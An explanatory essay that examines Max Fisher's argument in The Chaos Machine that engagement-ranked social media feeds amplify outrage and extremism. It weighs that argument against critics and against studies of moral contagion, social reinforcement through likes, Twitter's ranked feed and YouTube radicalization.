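# Max Fisher's The Chaos Machine: the argument that engagement-optimizing feeds spread outrage and extremism

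## What the book argues and who disagrees

*The Chaos Machine* is a 2022 book by Max Fisher, then an international reporter at The New York Times, about the software that chooses what people see on Facebook, YouTube and Twitter (now X). Fisher argues that this software, which the companies built to hold attention, came to favor moral outrage, conflict between groups, conspiracy theories and extremism, and that heavy use of it has changed individuals and whole societies. Moral outrage here means anger or disgust at a perceived moral wrong, usually with a wish to blame or punish someone.

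Fisher came to the subject from covering wars. He told Walt Hickey in the podcast interview *Max Fisher on The Chaos Machine* that he had thought of the platforms as "just websites" until he went to Myanmar about a year after the 2016 American election to report on the genocide of the Rohingya minority. People there kept tracing rumors and groups back to Facebook. He heard similar stories in other countries and began a series of articles in early 2018, including reports from Sri Lanka.

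A man Fisher calls Jacob, who reviewed posts for Facebook at an outsourcing firm, noticed those articles. Fisher recounts what followed in *How Big Tech's Obsession With Engagement Destabilized Society*, an excerpt from the book's opening. Jacob's team had seen posts grow more hateful and had the impression that the most inflammatory ones spread furthest. When his warnings went unanswered, Jacob copied more than 1,400 pages of Facebook's secret rules on what users may post and gave them to Fisher. Facebook then invited Fisher to its headquarters. Executives there answered hard questions about terrorists and hostile governments in detail, but when he asked about dangers arising from the product itself, which are the book's subject, "a mental wall went up".

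### Feeds and ranking

A feed is the list of posts or videos that a platform shows a user. In *Are You Outraged Yet?*, a review of the book, Miller lists the three feeds that matter most to Fisher: Facebook's news feed, YouTube's recommended videos and Twitter's curated timeline. Before Facebook launched its feed in 2006, users browsed one another's profiles. The feed showed them a constantly updated list of what all their friends had done. According to Air Mail's *The Chaos Machine*, it immediately filled with updates about people joining groups with names such as "Against News Feed".

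Platforms measure and try to increase engagement, which includes time spent, clicks, likes, comments and shares. In engagement-based ranking, a machine-learning system uses past behavior to predict how much engagement each post it could show a user will get, then shows the posts with the highest predictions first. The alternative critics usually have in mind is a chronological feed, which shows posts from followed accounts, newest first.

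### From advertising to outrage

Fisher begins with how platforms make money. They sell advertising, so every extra minute a user spends on them is worth something. Investors add to the pressure. In Science Friday's *Inside The 'Chaos Machine' Of Social Media* (2023), he says the venture capitalists who fund young technology companies want to sell them quickly at a high return, which requires the largest possible user base. But the number of people is limited, and so is the time each has in a day. Once growth became harder, he says, the companies entered an arms race for the remaining attention. They also expanded into poorer countries, where Facebook arranged with phone carriers to make its app free to use.

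Engineers then gave a learning system the goal of raising engagement. Such a system tries things, measures the response and does more of what worked, so it can end up promoting outrage without any concept of it. Fisher says explicitly that nobody in Silicon Valley turns up a "big dial" marked outrage. Engineers wanted people to stay longer, and material that provoked moral anger, or suggested that the viewer's own group was in danger, kept them there. He attributes this to evolution, since people depended on their groups for survival and are quick to notice threats to them. His example, in MPR News' *How the polarizing effect of social media is speeding up*, is someone who goes to YouTube for information about vaccines. Plain medical advice answers the question and ends the visit, but a video addressed to worried mothers as a community under threat gives the viewer a reason to come back.

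Fisher is not quite consistent about what the companies intended. In *The Chaos Machine*, a short summary he recorded of his own book, he says they designed their systems "to deliberately turn your greatest cognitive and emotional weaknesses against you", and a little later that "there's no one at the wheel". The two statements can be reconciled, because on his account the companies deliberately set out to capture attention but did not choose the outrage that came as a by-product. He faults them for keeping the system after learning what it did. He cites a 2018 presentation in which Facebook's own researchers warned that "our algorithms exploit the human brain's attraction to divisiveness", and says that executives shelved the work.

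Fisher told MPR News that people who open Facebook take the feed for a "neutral reflection" of what their community is talking about, when a ranking system has picked a small part of it. People misread the response to their own posts in the same way. A post with many likes seems to have pleased their friends, and one with none seems to have bored or annoyed them, but the ranking system may have shown the first to thousands of people and the second to almost nobody.

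That misreading matters because likes and shares are rewards. People repeat what earns approval, and unpredictable rewards, like those from a slot machine, are especially good at keeping them trying. Psychologists call this variable reinforcement. Fisher ties the habit to the brain chemical dopamine, which he calls "social media's accomplice inside your brain", a phrase quoted in the New York Journal of Books review of *The Chaos Machine*. Users who get attention for an angry post therefore write more of them, and Fisher believes, based largely on one experiment with a mock version of Twitter, that they also become angrier people offline. The ranking then has more outraged posts to choose from, and the cycle repeats.

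The last step in Fisher's argument is that subtle effects, multiplied across billions of people, change how societies work. He does not say that most users become extremists. He told MPR News that the effect is "subtle" for the great majority, though in the same answer he said that more time on social media makes people "significantly more polarized", with a much sharper view of the other party and a greater tendency to feel outrage. A small calculation shows how subtle effects could matter at this scale. Suppose hostility toward opponents follows a bell curve among two billion users, and the platforms raise everyone's hostility by a tenth of a standard deviation, too little for anyone to notice in a friend. The number of people more than three standard deviations above the old average would rise from about 2.7 million to about 3.7 million. But the argument works only if the platforms have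 some effect on individuals, however many users they have.

### The 200-post example

Fisher illustrates the argument with numbers in a passage that MPR News reproduces. In his example, a user's network produces 200 posts a day, and the user has time to read about 100. Because the platform favors outrage, Fisher writes, the user sees the most outraged half. The next year the network produces 400 posts a day and the user sees the most outraged quarter, and the year after that, the most outraged eighth. The posts the user sees therefore become more outraged on average, even if nobody in the network gets angrier.

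Fisher does not say how many of the posts are outraged. If 10 percent are, then 200 posts include 20 outraged ones, and a system that ranks purely by outrage puts all 20 among the 100 that the user reads. Outrage then makes up 20 percent of what the user reads, rising to 40 percent with 400 posts and 80 percent with 800. With 1,600 posts, 160 outraged posts compete for 100 places, and the user sees no calm posts. A random selection would keep outrage at 10 percent in every case.

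This result depends on two assumptions. The first is that outraged posts remain 10 percent of all posts. The figures are too low if rewards teach people to post more angrily, as Fisher thinks, and too high if most of the new posts are recipes and holiday pictures. The second assumption, that outrage determines a post's rank, is more doubtful. Platforms rank posts by predicted engagement, and outrage is at most one of the things that raise it, along with news such as a cousin's wedding.

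A weaker ranking system might pick posts partly by chance, with an outraged post three times as likely as a calm one to be chosen at each pick. Or it might sort strictly by a score that depends on many things, with outraged posts scoring one standard deviation higher on average. The table gives the approximate share of outraged posts among the 100 posts the user reads.

| How the feed chooses | 200 posts supplied | 400 posts | 800 posts |
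|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Outraged posts three times as likely at each pick | 17% | 21% | 23% |
| Strict sorting by a score that outrage raises | 16% | 23% | 31% |
| Strict sorting by outrage alone | 20% | 40% | 80% |

Under the second rule, the share can never pass 25 percent, however much people post. Under the third, it keeps climbing, but slowly. So a fixed preference for outrage can distort a feed more as supply grows, even if what people post stays the same. The share rises dramatically fast only under the assumption that the feed ranks purely by outrage, and only measurement can show how strongly real feeds favor outrage.

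### What Fisher concedes

Critics sometimes respond to a cruder argument than the one Fisher makes. He says in the book's opening that Silicon Valley is not to blame for the psychological weaknesses that lead people to do harm, for the deep polarization that users brought with them, or for the funding model that produced its companies. He is fond of a remark he heard from a Sri Lankan politician: "The germs are ours, but Facebook is the wind." Of Myanmar, he told Science Friday that social media "was not the only cause".

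Fisher suggested to Hickey that American polarization might have 30 causes that multiply one another. If a product makes things worse "by 10 percent, by 30 percent, by 70 percent", he said, that is significant even though the problem had to exist already. This is a fair point, and it answers the objection that racism is older than Facebook. But it also makes the thesis hard to pin down, because the argument needs at least a rough estimate of the effect's size, and Fisher's concessions leave that open. A platform that worsened polarization by 70 percent might justify the book's title, while one that worsened it by 10 percent would be one problem among many.

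### The opposing views

The companies answer that platforms amplify what society already contains. Facebook's head of global policy told Fisher during his visit that there was "nothing new about the types of abuse that you see" and that only the power of amplification was new. Nick Clegg, a former British deputy prime minister who was then Facebook's head of global affairs, gave the fullest version of this answer. In *You and the Algorithm*, Clegg (2021) objected that critics portray people as "powerless victims, robbed of their free will". A ranking system works from the friends, groups and pages a user has chosen and from the user's past clicks. The essay, which SmartCompany republished, compares user and algorithm to a couple in which one partner shops for the ingredients and the other cooks, so both are responsible for dinner. If we dislike what we are served, Clegg argued, we should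 "look at ourselves in the mirror" (quoted in City A.M., *Nick Clegg defends Facebook algorithms as platform revamps news feed*). Clegg did allow that the systems were too opaque and that users should have more control. In September 2025, after leaving the company, he told an Intelligence Squared audience that the charge of algorithmic polarization is overblown.

Clegg was paid to hold this view in 2021, which is a reason to check it but not to dismiss it. A more serious problem is that Fisher already accepts that platforms amplify. He objects that they amplify selectively, boosting outrage and tribal feeling but not appeals to unity. Fisher sometimes overstates this, as when he told Hickey that outrage travels well because platforms push it and not because people respond to it. A feed ranked by predicted engagement pushes a post because people respond to that kind of post. Fisher and Clegg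 disagree about how much the ranking adds to that response.

In *Right-Wing YouTube*, the political scientists Kevin Munger and Joseph Phillips (2022) give a supply-and-demand account of right-wing video. On the supply side, YouTube made political video very cheap to produce, since one person can make an hour of talk in an hour, and devoted fans will pay for it through donations. Demand came from people, many of them young men, whom unemployment, isolation and distrust of institutions had already made receptive. Television had offered them nothing so extreme. In an earlier version, which Horta Ribeiro (2019) quotes and criticizes, Munger and Phillips wrote that "the audience already existed". In their account, the new supply let this audience switch to programs closer to its own views, and recommendations help viewers and creators find each other but do not convert moderates. They locate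 the threat in the communities that form around creators, where hosts and committed viewers build up a radical outlook together. In *The YouTube Apparatus*, Munger (2024) puts audience measurement at the center of the account, arguing that creators see their likes and views and adapt. This is close to Fisher's point about rewards, with creators as the ones being trained, and it could hold even on a site that ranked nothing.

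Chris Bail, a sociologist at Duke University, also doubts that algorithms radicalize many people. In *Breaking the Social Media Prism*, he says this may be "exceptionally rare", affecting fewer than 2 percent of people or maybe one in a hundred thousand. (Among two billion users, the first figure would mean up to 40 million people and the second 20,000.) Bail argues instead that people use social media to work out who they are. They try out versions of themselves, watch how others react, and keep the version that brings status. In his account, extremists find a welcome they lack elsewhere, moderates get abuse and fall silent, and everyone comes to think the other side is more extreme than it is. Bail told Duke Today (2021) that platforms "certainly deserve a lot of blame", but that user behavior is the main driver. Fisher could accept nearly all of this description, but he and Bail disagree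 about whether status seeking or the ranking of posts matters more.

A more recent objection shifts some of the blame from users to the network. On this view, ranking is only one way that provocative posts spread, and Larooij and Törnberg (2025) describe another in *Can We Fix Social Media?* When someone reposts a message, their followers see an account they had not known about, and some of them follow it. People tend to repost what stirs them, so accounts that stir people gain followers, and their next message starts with a larger audience. This requires only posting, reposting and following. Larooij and Törnberg built a simulated platform with language models as users, and report that it produced partisan clusters, a small elite with most of the attention, and a slight advantage for more partisan users. They present this as happening without recommendation algorithms, but that is not quite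 right, because half of each simulated timeline consisted of posts from accounts the user did not follow, and the simulation favored popular ones. The mechanism is still plausible, and if it is strong, Fisher is wrong to put the blame on ranking.

Tamsin Shaw's objection is philosophical. In *The science of the Nudge*, her review for The New York Times, she calls the book "authoritative and devastating" but disputes its picture of the mind. In a passage that Book Marks reprints, she writes that human judgment and morality "aren't reducible to instinctual drives that can be manipulated". Plenty of people spend years on these platforms without joining a mob or a cult, and a theory made up only of triggers and responses cannot explain why. Shaw wants researchers to ask what protects these people, and she expects the answer to include education, critical thinking and the general quality of the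 information around them. Fisher partly agrees. His own summary ends by calling an understanding of one's mind "the first line of defense", advice that would be useless if people acted only on reflex. He might add that the platforms can change a society without changing every user.

Three questions remain disputed, and there is evidence on each. The first is whether outrage spreads further than other material, and whether people learn to express more of it when they get likes for it. The second is whether feeds turn ordinary users into extremists or serve people who already lean that way. The third is whether users would become any less angry or divided if a platform switched off engagement-based ranking.

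## Does outrage spread, and do likes teach it?

Fisher describes a single process in which outrage spreads, likes and shares teach users to produce more of it, and the ranking spreads it further. Each of these claims could be true without the others. Angry posts might spread on any site, ranked or not, because people enjoy sharing them. Likes might lead people to post more often but no more angrily. And a feed might be full of outrage only because its user follows outraged accounts.

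### Moral-emotional words and retweets

Much of the research on whether outrage spreads builds on a 2017 Twitter study by Brady, Wills and colleagues, *Emotion shapes the diffusion of moralized content in social networks*. They collected 563,312 tweets about gun control, same-sex marriage and climate change, and counted the words in each tweet that appeared in existing dictionaries of moral and emotional words. They called words in both dictionaries, such as "hate", moral-emotional. They then estimated how retweets varied with each kind of word, adjusting for factors such as the author's number of followers and whether the tweet had a link or a picture.

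Each additional moral-emotional word in a tweet was associated with 19 percent more retweets on gun control, 17 percent more on same-sex marriage and 24 percent more on climate change, or about 20 percent on average. Brady and colleagues named this pattern moral contagion. Words that were moral but not emotional made little or no difference. The increases compound, so three moral-emotional words predict 1.20 × 1.20 × 1.20 = 1.73 times as many retweets, or 173 instead of 100.

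However, moral-emotional language includes words like "compassion" as well as expressions of outrage. Tweets about same-sex marriage had 92 percent more retweets for each positive moral-emotional word and 13 percent fewer for each negative one. Most people tweeting about the subject at the time supported same-sex marriage, and many were celebrating. On climate change, each negative word was associated with 31 percent more retweets, while positive words made no clear difference. Expressions of anger were also associated with more retweets on climate change and fewer on same-sex marriage. People seem to have shared strong moral feeling when it suited the mood of the discussion, so the finding is narrower than "outrage spreads".

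Rathje, Van Bavel and van der Linden (2021), in *Out-group animosity drives engagement on social media*, analyzed 2.7 million Facebook and Twitter posts by American news outlets and members of Congress. Users shared posts about the opposing political side about twice as often as posts about their own. This finding is closer to the tribal conflict Fisher writes about, but like the 2017 study's, it is a correlation.

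### The XYZ objection

In *Reconsidering Evidence of Moral Contagion in Online Social Networks*, Burton, Cruz and Hahn (2021) reproduced the 2017 results from the original data, then applied the same method to six other collections of tweets. They also applied it to the number of times the letters X, Y and Z occurred in a tweet, which could not plausibly matter. The table gives their estimates of how sharing changed with each additional word or letter, before they added any controls.

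| Subject of the tweets | Number of tweets | Each moral-emotional word | Each X, Y or Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| COVID-19 | 172,697 | +15% | +8% |
| #MeToo | 151,035 | −9% | +13% |
| Mueller report | 39,068 | +28% | +12% |
| 2016 US election | 8,233 | no clear change | +1% |
| Brexit result | 5,660 | no clear change | no clear change |
| Women's March | 3,778 | no clear change | −11% |

Moral contagion appeared in only two of the six collections. Burton and colleagues could add the 2017 controls for those two, and the effect then disappeared for COVID-19 but survived for the Mueller report. The letters predicted sharing better than the moral-emotional words did in five of the six collections, but they beat the full 2017 model, which also counts purely moral and purely emotional words, in only two.

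Letter counts may predict sharing for mundane reasons. "You", "they" and "my" all contain a Y, so letter counts vary across nearly all tweets, while many tweets contain no moral-emotional words. Longer tweets also have more of every letter. This strengthens the objection, because moral-emotional words could predict sharing for equally mundane reasons. Burton and colleagues allow that moral contagion "may very well exist" and that laboratory work seems to support it, but they object to inferring it from this kind of data alone.

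Two out of six is weaker evidence against the effect than it sounds, though. The Brexit and Women's March collections are so small that their results are compatible with either a large fall in sharing or a rise of more than 12 percent per word. The election collection contains only tweets that already had more than 1,000 retweets, so it is little help in explaining why some tweets spread and others do not. #MeToo is the clear counterexample, because the collection is large and the effect was in the opposite direction.

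Brady, Rathje and colleagues (2025) answered with a much larger test in *Estimating the effect size of moral contagion in online networks*. Using a method they had registered in advance, they analyzed 849,266 new messages and found 15 percent more sharing per moral-emotional word. They then pooled 27 studies from five laboratories, covering 4.8 million messages, and found a 12 percent increase per word, with a margin of error from 6 to 19 percent. Three such words would raise 100 retweets to 140 at 12 percent per word, or to 119 at 6 percent.

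This reply settles whether the pattern holds on average beyond the original three topics, but it does not answer the objection about cause. People who write in moral-emotional language may have more devoted followers, or may write that way when a news story has everyone sharing more than usual. Repeating the same correlation cannot rule out either explanation. The pattern also varies a good deal around the average. *The Impact of Blame Attribution on Moral Contagion in Controversial Events*, a study of Chinese social media, found that moral-emotional language spread widely when people framed an issue as the fault of individuals, but that it could reduce sharing in debates where blame was mixed.

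Better measurement will not show whether moral language causes retweets either. *Revisiting Moral Contagion Theory in Social Media Data* (Cheng, Rice and colleagues, 2025) used a language model instead of dictionaries to identify moral language in the three original collections and Burton's six. Moral language predicted more retweets in seven of the nine, often by a far larger margin than in the earlier work, but I would not rely on the size of those margins.

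The model agreed with human coders on 72 percent of tweets, hardly better than the dictionaries' 68 to 70 percent. The comparison also mixes two measures. For COVID-19, #MeToo and the Mueller report, the dictionary figures match Burton's for moral-emotional words, while the new figures are for moral language in general. Cheng and colleagues plan a separate study of causation.

Retweet counts are also limited as evidence for Fisher's argument because readers can only retweet what they see, and Twitter's ranking helped determine what they saw. A figure of 12 or 20 percent therefore combines readers' taste for moral emotion with any boost the ranking gave it.

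### What likes teach

Likes affect how often people post. *A computational reward learning account of social media engagement* (Lindström, Bellander and colleagues, 2021) analyzed more than a million posts by 4,168 people on Instagram and on three forums about men's fashion, women's fashion and gardening. It used a model from animal research, in which a rat presses a lever faster when pressing brings food more often, because each pause means more missed food. Users likewise posted more frequently when their posts had been earning more likes. For about 70 percent of the Instagram users, this model fit better than one in which likes made no difference, and an experiment with 176 people confirmed that the rewards caused the change. This supports Fisher's picture of approval as a reward, but only for the timing of posts, not their content.

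In *How social learning amplifies moral outrage expression in online social networks*, Brady, McLoughlin and colleagues (2021) trained a program to recognize outrage and applied it to 12.7 million tweets by 7,331 users. Users who received more likes and shares for outraged tweets were more likely to express outrage later. As with moral contagion, this pattern alone doesn't establish cause, since a growing scandal could bring both more likes for today's outrage and more outrage tomorrow. The team also ran two experiments, with 240 people in all, in which the researchers controlled which posts earned approval. The results also supported the idea that approval teaches outrage. The experiments are small, but they make this the best-supported causal step in Fisher's account.

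People also adjusted to those around them, expressing more outrage in networks where it was common. Likes and shares had more effect on what users did next in moderate networks than in ideologically extreme ones, perhaps because outrage was already a habit in the extreme networks. Molly Crockett, one of the study's authors, told Yale Alumni Magazine that this "suggests how moderate groups can become radicalized". Her claim goes somewhat beyond the result, because a person can tweet more angrily without adopting more extreme opinions.

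Fisher also says that participants became more prone to outrage even offline, but the findings in Brady, McLoughlin and colleagues' summary all concern outrage expressed online. A user who discovers that angry tweets get likes may become an angrier person, or may only learn to express more anger on Twitter. Researchers would have to measure what people feel, or how they behave away from the site, to tell which is happening.

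Some evidence suggests that posts are a poor guide to how their writers feel. In *Overperception of moral outrage in online social networks*, Brady, Luo and colleagues asked Twitter users how outraged they were around the time they posted, then asked other people to judge the users' outrage from the same messages. The observers consistently inferred more outrage than the users reported, though users may also play down their own anger, so the gap may not be entirely the observers' mistake. In later experiments, people who saw a feed full of the messages that observers had most overestimated thought the network as a whole was more outraged and more extreme, and that outrage was more socially acceptable.

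Carriere (2026), in *A comment on "Overperception of moral outrage in online social networks"*, rechecked this work for the Institute for Replication. A processing error had duplicated observations in the first three of the five studies, but Carriere found the same effects after correcting it. The check confirms the calculations, but because it used the original data, it doesn't show that new participants would react the same way.

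Together with the 2021 findings, this suggests how a network could become more hostile without its members becoming much angrier. If people adjust to the outrage around them but overestimate it, they will adjust to a level higher than the real one. Public argument would still get worse, as Fisher says it has. But this process resembles Bail's account, in which users misjudge one another, at least as much as it resembles Fisher's. It also requires only posts and likes, so it could happen on a chronological feed too.

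### What Twitter's ranking added

Testing Fisher's claim that platforms push outrage requires comparing the same person's feed with and without the ranking. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) made this comparison without Twitter's help in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*. In February 2023 they recruited 806 American users, who installed a browser extension that recorded and hid the first ten tweets in their engagement-ranked feeds. The researchers also collected the ten newest tweets from accounts each user followed. Users then answered questions about all the tweets, mixed together in random order. Many took part more than once, which produced 1,730 pairs of feeds.

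In an earlier version of the paper, the researchers report that 62 percent of political tweets in the ranked feed expressed anger, against 52 percent in the chronological feed, and 46 percent expressed hostility toward the other political side, against 38 percent. Tweets from the ranked feed also left readers feeling angrier and somewhat worse about their political opponents, though slightly happier as well. The comparison holds constant whom each user follows, so the ranking added outrage beyond what came from users' own choice of accounts, though more than half the political tweets were angry even in the chronological feed.

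These figures also allow a rough estimate of how strongly a real feed favors outrage, which Fisher's 200-post example leaves open. If the system picks posts partly by chance from a large supply, it must be about one and a half times as likely to pick an angry political tweet as a calm one to raise the angry share from 52 to 62 percent. If outraged posts made up 10 percent of the supply, as in the earlier calculation, that preference would raise them to about 14 percent of the feed, however many posts people wrote. A single snapshot cannot show whether the real feed works more like this or more like strict sorting by a score.

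For each tweet in the survey, the researchers also asked users whether they wanted to see tweets like it. Users slightly preferred the ranked feed overall, but they liked its political tweets less than those in the chronological feed. Twitter's own experiments had found that the ranking made people spend more time on the site. So the ranking held people's attention partly with political material they said they did not want. This weakens Clegg's suggestion that users who dislike their feeds should look at their own behavior.

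The survey answers were not especially high-minded, which weakens the objection that people tell surveys what sounds respectable. When Milli and colleagues built each user a feed from the ten tweets that user most wanted, hostility toward the user's own side fell, while hostility toward the other side stayed about the same. The ranked feed had also contained more political tweets from the other side than the chronological feed, 16 percent against 11 percent, so some of what users disliked about its politics may have been hearing from their opponents.

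Contrary to what Fisher told Hickey, Twitter still ranked tweets based on users' responses. In 2023 its system predicted ten kinds of engagement with each tweet, including retweets, replies and spending at least two minutes on it.

The audit took place only a few months after Elon Musk bought Twitter, so its results call for some caution. Efstratiou, Duskin and colleagues (2025), in *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court*, reanalyzed the data to see which accounts gained from the ranking. In a politically balanced group of 376 participants, Musk's account reached 94 people through the chronological feed and 179 through the ranked one. Six news organizations were among the ten most widely seen accounts in the chronological feed, but none of them were in the ranked feed's top ten. Accounts that posted more agitating material gained visibility, as did accounts that Musk replied to or retweeted.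 Efstratiou and colleagues describe these as associations, not strict causal effects. The findings fit Fisher's view that the system rewards provocation, but a feed in which the owner was so prominent may be a poor guide to Facebook or YouTube, or even to Twitter a year earlier.

The audit may also understate what ranking does over time. If Fisher is right that ranking and rewards reinforce each other, people write more outraged tweets, and these also appear in the chronological feed, where they are counted as outrage that would have existed anyway. Milli and colleagues raise this possibility. Ranking may therefore have caused some of the anger in the 52 percent, and some may come from likes alone or from American politics in 2023. To separate these causes, researchers would have to track what people write, as well as what they see, for months or years after the ranking changes.

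## Do feeds make extremists or serve people who already lean that way?

A feed can make people angrier without turning any of them into extremists. Fisher's argument that feeds do create extremists depends heavily on YouTube, and he mostly describes the system it used until 2019. That year the company began to recommend less "borderline" material, meaning videos that come close to breaking its rules. It said that people then spent half as much time watching such videos through recommendations. Fisher could therefore be right about the old system even if later studies are right about the new one.

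### Fisher's evidence on YouTube

Fisher relies on Guillaume Chaslot, a former YouTube engineer who became a critic of its recommendations, and on a 2018 study by Kaiser and Rauchfleisch. *How YouTube helps to unite the Right* mapped which channels YouTube recommended alongside each other. Kaiser and Rauchfleisch started with 1,356 channels belonging to the left, the right, politicians and popular entertainers, added the channels these promoted on their own pages, and followed YouTube's recommendations for three steps, which gave them a map of 13,529 channels. Fox News and the Republican Party shared a cluster with the conspiracy broadcaster Alex Jones, and a second cluster of white nationalists and other far-right channels was nearby. Kaiser and Rauchfleisch concluded that a conservative on YouTube was only "one or two clicks away" from extremism.

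If each page offers 20 recommendations, two clicks can lead to as many as 400 pages, and the map does not record which ones anyone visited. A later *Systematic review* of research on YouTube's recommendations has the same problem. Six of its seven studies of extremist content implicated the recommendation system in pathways to that content. In one of the six, the pathway was that viewers could get from an anti-extremist message to an extremist video in two clicks.

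Kaiser and Rauchfleisch write that YouTube's recommendation system does not create "something that is not already there", but connects channels that might otherwise have stayed isolated. In Brookings' *How YouTube helps form homogeneous online communities*, they report that most recommendations in Germany and the United States stayed within one community of channels. That fits the idea of a bubble better than the idea that recommendations gradually lead moderates to extremism. However, on their American map, the bubble around Fox News already included Alex Jones.

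In *How YouTube Radicalized Brazil*, a 2019 New York Times article, Fisher and Amanda Taub describe Matheus Dominguez, a teenager who used YouTube to learn the guitar. The site recommended an amateur guitar teacher who also posted far-right rants, then other far-right figures, including Jair Bolsonaro, a marginal congressman who later became president. A local official of Bolsonaro's party said that he himself had no ideological background until YouTube played him one right-wing video after another, and that "it was like that with everyone."

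These people were not looking for politics, so they are counterexamples to the view that YouTube only serves existing tastes. But Fisher and Taub found them among people who had already joined the movement. Their story doesn't include viewers who saw the same videos and did not join, so it can't show how often a recommendation had this effect.

The article also cites two research projects. In one, a team at the Federal University of Minas Gerais found that right-wing channels' audiences grew faster than others, and that favorable mentions of Bolsonaro multiplied after YouTube changed its algorithm, while polls still showed he was unpopular. Fisher and Taub infer from this that YouTube was doing more than reflecting opinion. But a politician can have a small, devoted following online long before most voters like him. In the other, Kaiser, Rauchfleisch and Yasodara Córdova programmed a server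 in Brazil to repeatedly open a popular channel or search term and follow the top recommendations, which it did thousands of times. Videos about politics, and even entertainment, often led to right-wing conspiracy channels. YouTube disputed the method and said its internal data contradicted the result, but refused to share the data.

The findings on health are harder to dismiss, because someone who looks up the Zika virus has not shown any taste for conspiracy theories. The same team found that YouTube often directed people to conspiracy channels after they searched for information about Zika or watched a reputable medical video. A YouTube spokesman confirmed this, called it unintended and promised changes to the search tool. Doctors told Fisher and Taub that patients were citing such videos when they refused vaccines and mosquito control.

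### Who watched far-right videos before 2019

*Auditing Radicalization Pathways on YouTube* (Horta Ribeiro, Ottoni and colleagues, 2020) tracked commenters across more than 330,000 videos. People who commented on milder channels that opposed progressive politics were more likely to comment later on channels of the alt-right, a loose white-nationalist movement. YouTube recommended alt-right channels to viewers of the milder ones, but the researchers found no direct recommendations from mainstream media to the alt-right. The path they found therefore started from channels already somewhat to the right, and researchers cannot tell from comments whether recommendations or people's own interests led them along it. Comments are also rare, as one popular Jordan Peterson video had 4.7 million views and about ten thousand comments.

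*Examining the consumption of radical content on YouTube* (Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues, 2020) used browsing records from 309,813 Americans between January 2016 and December 2019, which makes it the most useful study of the system Fisher wrote about. People who mainly watched far-right channels made up about 0.05 percent of users, and their number fell slightly after late 2016. But far-right videos' share of all viewing time rose from 0.17 to 0.30 percent. The share for channels the researchers call "anti-woke", meaning those defined by their opposition to progressive ideas about race and identity, rose from 0.31 to 1.02 percent.

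The table gives the page people had open immediately before they watched a video of each kind. It omits a few less common routes.

| Kind of video | Another YouTube video | A site outside YouTube | YouTube homepage | Search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 40% | 34% | 11% | 10% |
| Center | 32% | 40% | 9% | 14% |
| Anti-woke | 39% | 36% | 12% | 7% |
| Right | 38% | 40% | 7% | 9% |
| Far right | 36% | 41% | 8% | 6% |

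The first column is not highest in the last row, where it should peak if recommendations had been drawing people to the far right in particular. People also didn't watch more far-right material as a session went on, or in longer sessions. Viewers of far-right videos on YouTube were about three times as likely as the average user to visit far-right sites elsewhere. Hosseinmardi and colleagues conclude that what people watched mostly reflected preferences they already had.

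The figures are more compatible with Fisher's argument than that conclusion suggests. YouTube also chooses what appears on its homepage, so recommendations could account for up to 44 percent of far-right views, and somewhat more if videos were playing automatically in background tabs. More importantly, counting views can hide how people first found a channel. Suppose a recommendation introduces a man to a far-right channel, and he then returns 99 times through links on other sites. Recommendations would account for 1 percent of his views, although he might never have found the channel without one.

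Monthly movements between groups are also hard to interpret. About 2 percent of people in the anti-woke group moved to the far-right group from one month to the next. If everyone had the same 2 percent chance each month, about one in five of those who otherwise stayed in the anti-woke group would spend at least a month in the far-right group within a year. That figure overstates how many would be converted, because a minute of political viewing in a month was enough to place someone in a group. Each month, 6 percent of the far-right group also moved to the anti-woke group. Hosseinmardi and colleagues are right that this does not look like a one-way gateway, but these movements do not rule out lasting change in a minority.

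### After the changes

Ledwich and Zaitsev (2019), in *Algorithmic Extremism*, went further and claimed to refute the idea that YouTube's recommendations radicalize viewers. They classified 816 political channels and recorded what YouTube recommended beside their videos, using mainly data from 2019. The recommendations favored mainstream outlets, including Fox News, over independent creators of every kind. White-nationalist and conspiracy channels received almost no recommendations. The study tested four claims and found partial support for only one, that YouTube keeps viewers among similar channels.

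But *Algorithmic Extremism* used recommendations collected through an anonymous account that had never watched anything. In *A critique of "Algorithmic Extremism"*, McCann pointed out that YouTube's own engineers describe a system that relies on viewing history, so the results apply only to newcomers. The Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan made the same criticism. According to the Columbia Journalism Review, Ledwich replied that much of the research on the other side also lacked personalized data. That is true and weakens that research, but it doesn't make his own evidence any stronger.

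In *Subscriptions and external links help drive resentful users* (2022), Chen, Nyhan and colleagues used a browser extension to record what 1,181 Americans, with their consent, watched on YouTube and were recommended there between July and December 2020. Only 6 percent watched any video from an extremist channel, and 0.6 percent accounted for 80 percent of the time spent on such channels. About 85 percent of the views of these channels' videos came from people who already subscribed to at least one extremist channel.

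Many participants had answered questions about race and gender in 2018, two years before their viewing was recorded. Those who had expressed the most hostility toward women later watched far more of both extremist channels and "alternative" ones, a milder category that included Joe Rogan's. For the alternative channels, the researchers' model predicts less than a minute of viewing a week at the lowest level of hostility and more than six hours at the highest. The hostility came before the recorded viewing, though not necessarily before the person's first such video.

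The researchers also defined a rabbit hole strictly, counting only cases where someone followed a recommendation to a more extreme kind of channel while subscribed to no channel of that kind. Over a typical 133 days of recording, 3 percent of participants did this at least once, and 1 percent reached an extremist channel that way. One percent of about 250 million American users would be 2.5 million people, but most of them may have watched one video and left.

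Under this definition, someone who discovered a channel through a recommendation in 2017 and subscribed to it would count in 2020 as having sought it out. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the most susceptible people may already have been radicalized before 2019. The study is therefore good evidence that YouTube rarely led new people to extremists in late 2020, but poor evidence about how the existing audience had formed.

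The results of tests with automated accounts seem to conflict. For *Auditing YouTube's recommendation system for ideologically congenial, extreme, and problematic recommendations*, Haroon and colleagues trained accounts on videos of different political leanings and had them keep clicking the next suggested video. Only the very right-wing accounts got more and more far-right recommendations as they went on. *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots* (Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues, 2023) found that recommendations had, if anything, a moderating effect.

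The later experiment, run in early 2023, gave four logged-in accounts the same 60 videos from a real person's viewing history. One account then watched the person's next 60 videos. Of the other three, one took the top suggestion each time, one chose at random from the suggestions beside the video, and one chose at random from the homepage. The accounts that followed recommendations ended up with less partisan videos than the person had chosen, and the gap was largest for heavy viewers of far-right videos. When an account switched from far-right to moderate videos, the far-right suggestions beside the video disappeared after 30 to 40 videos, though a few remained on the homepage much longer.

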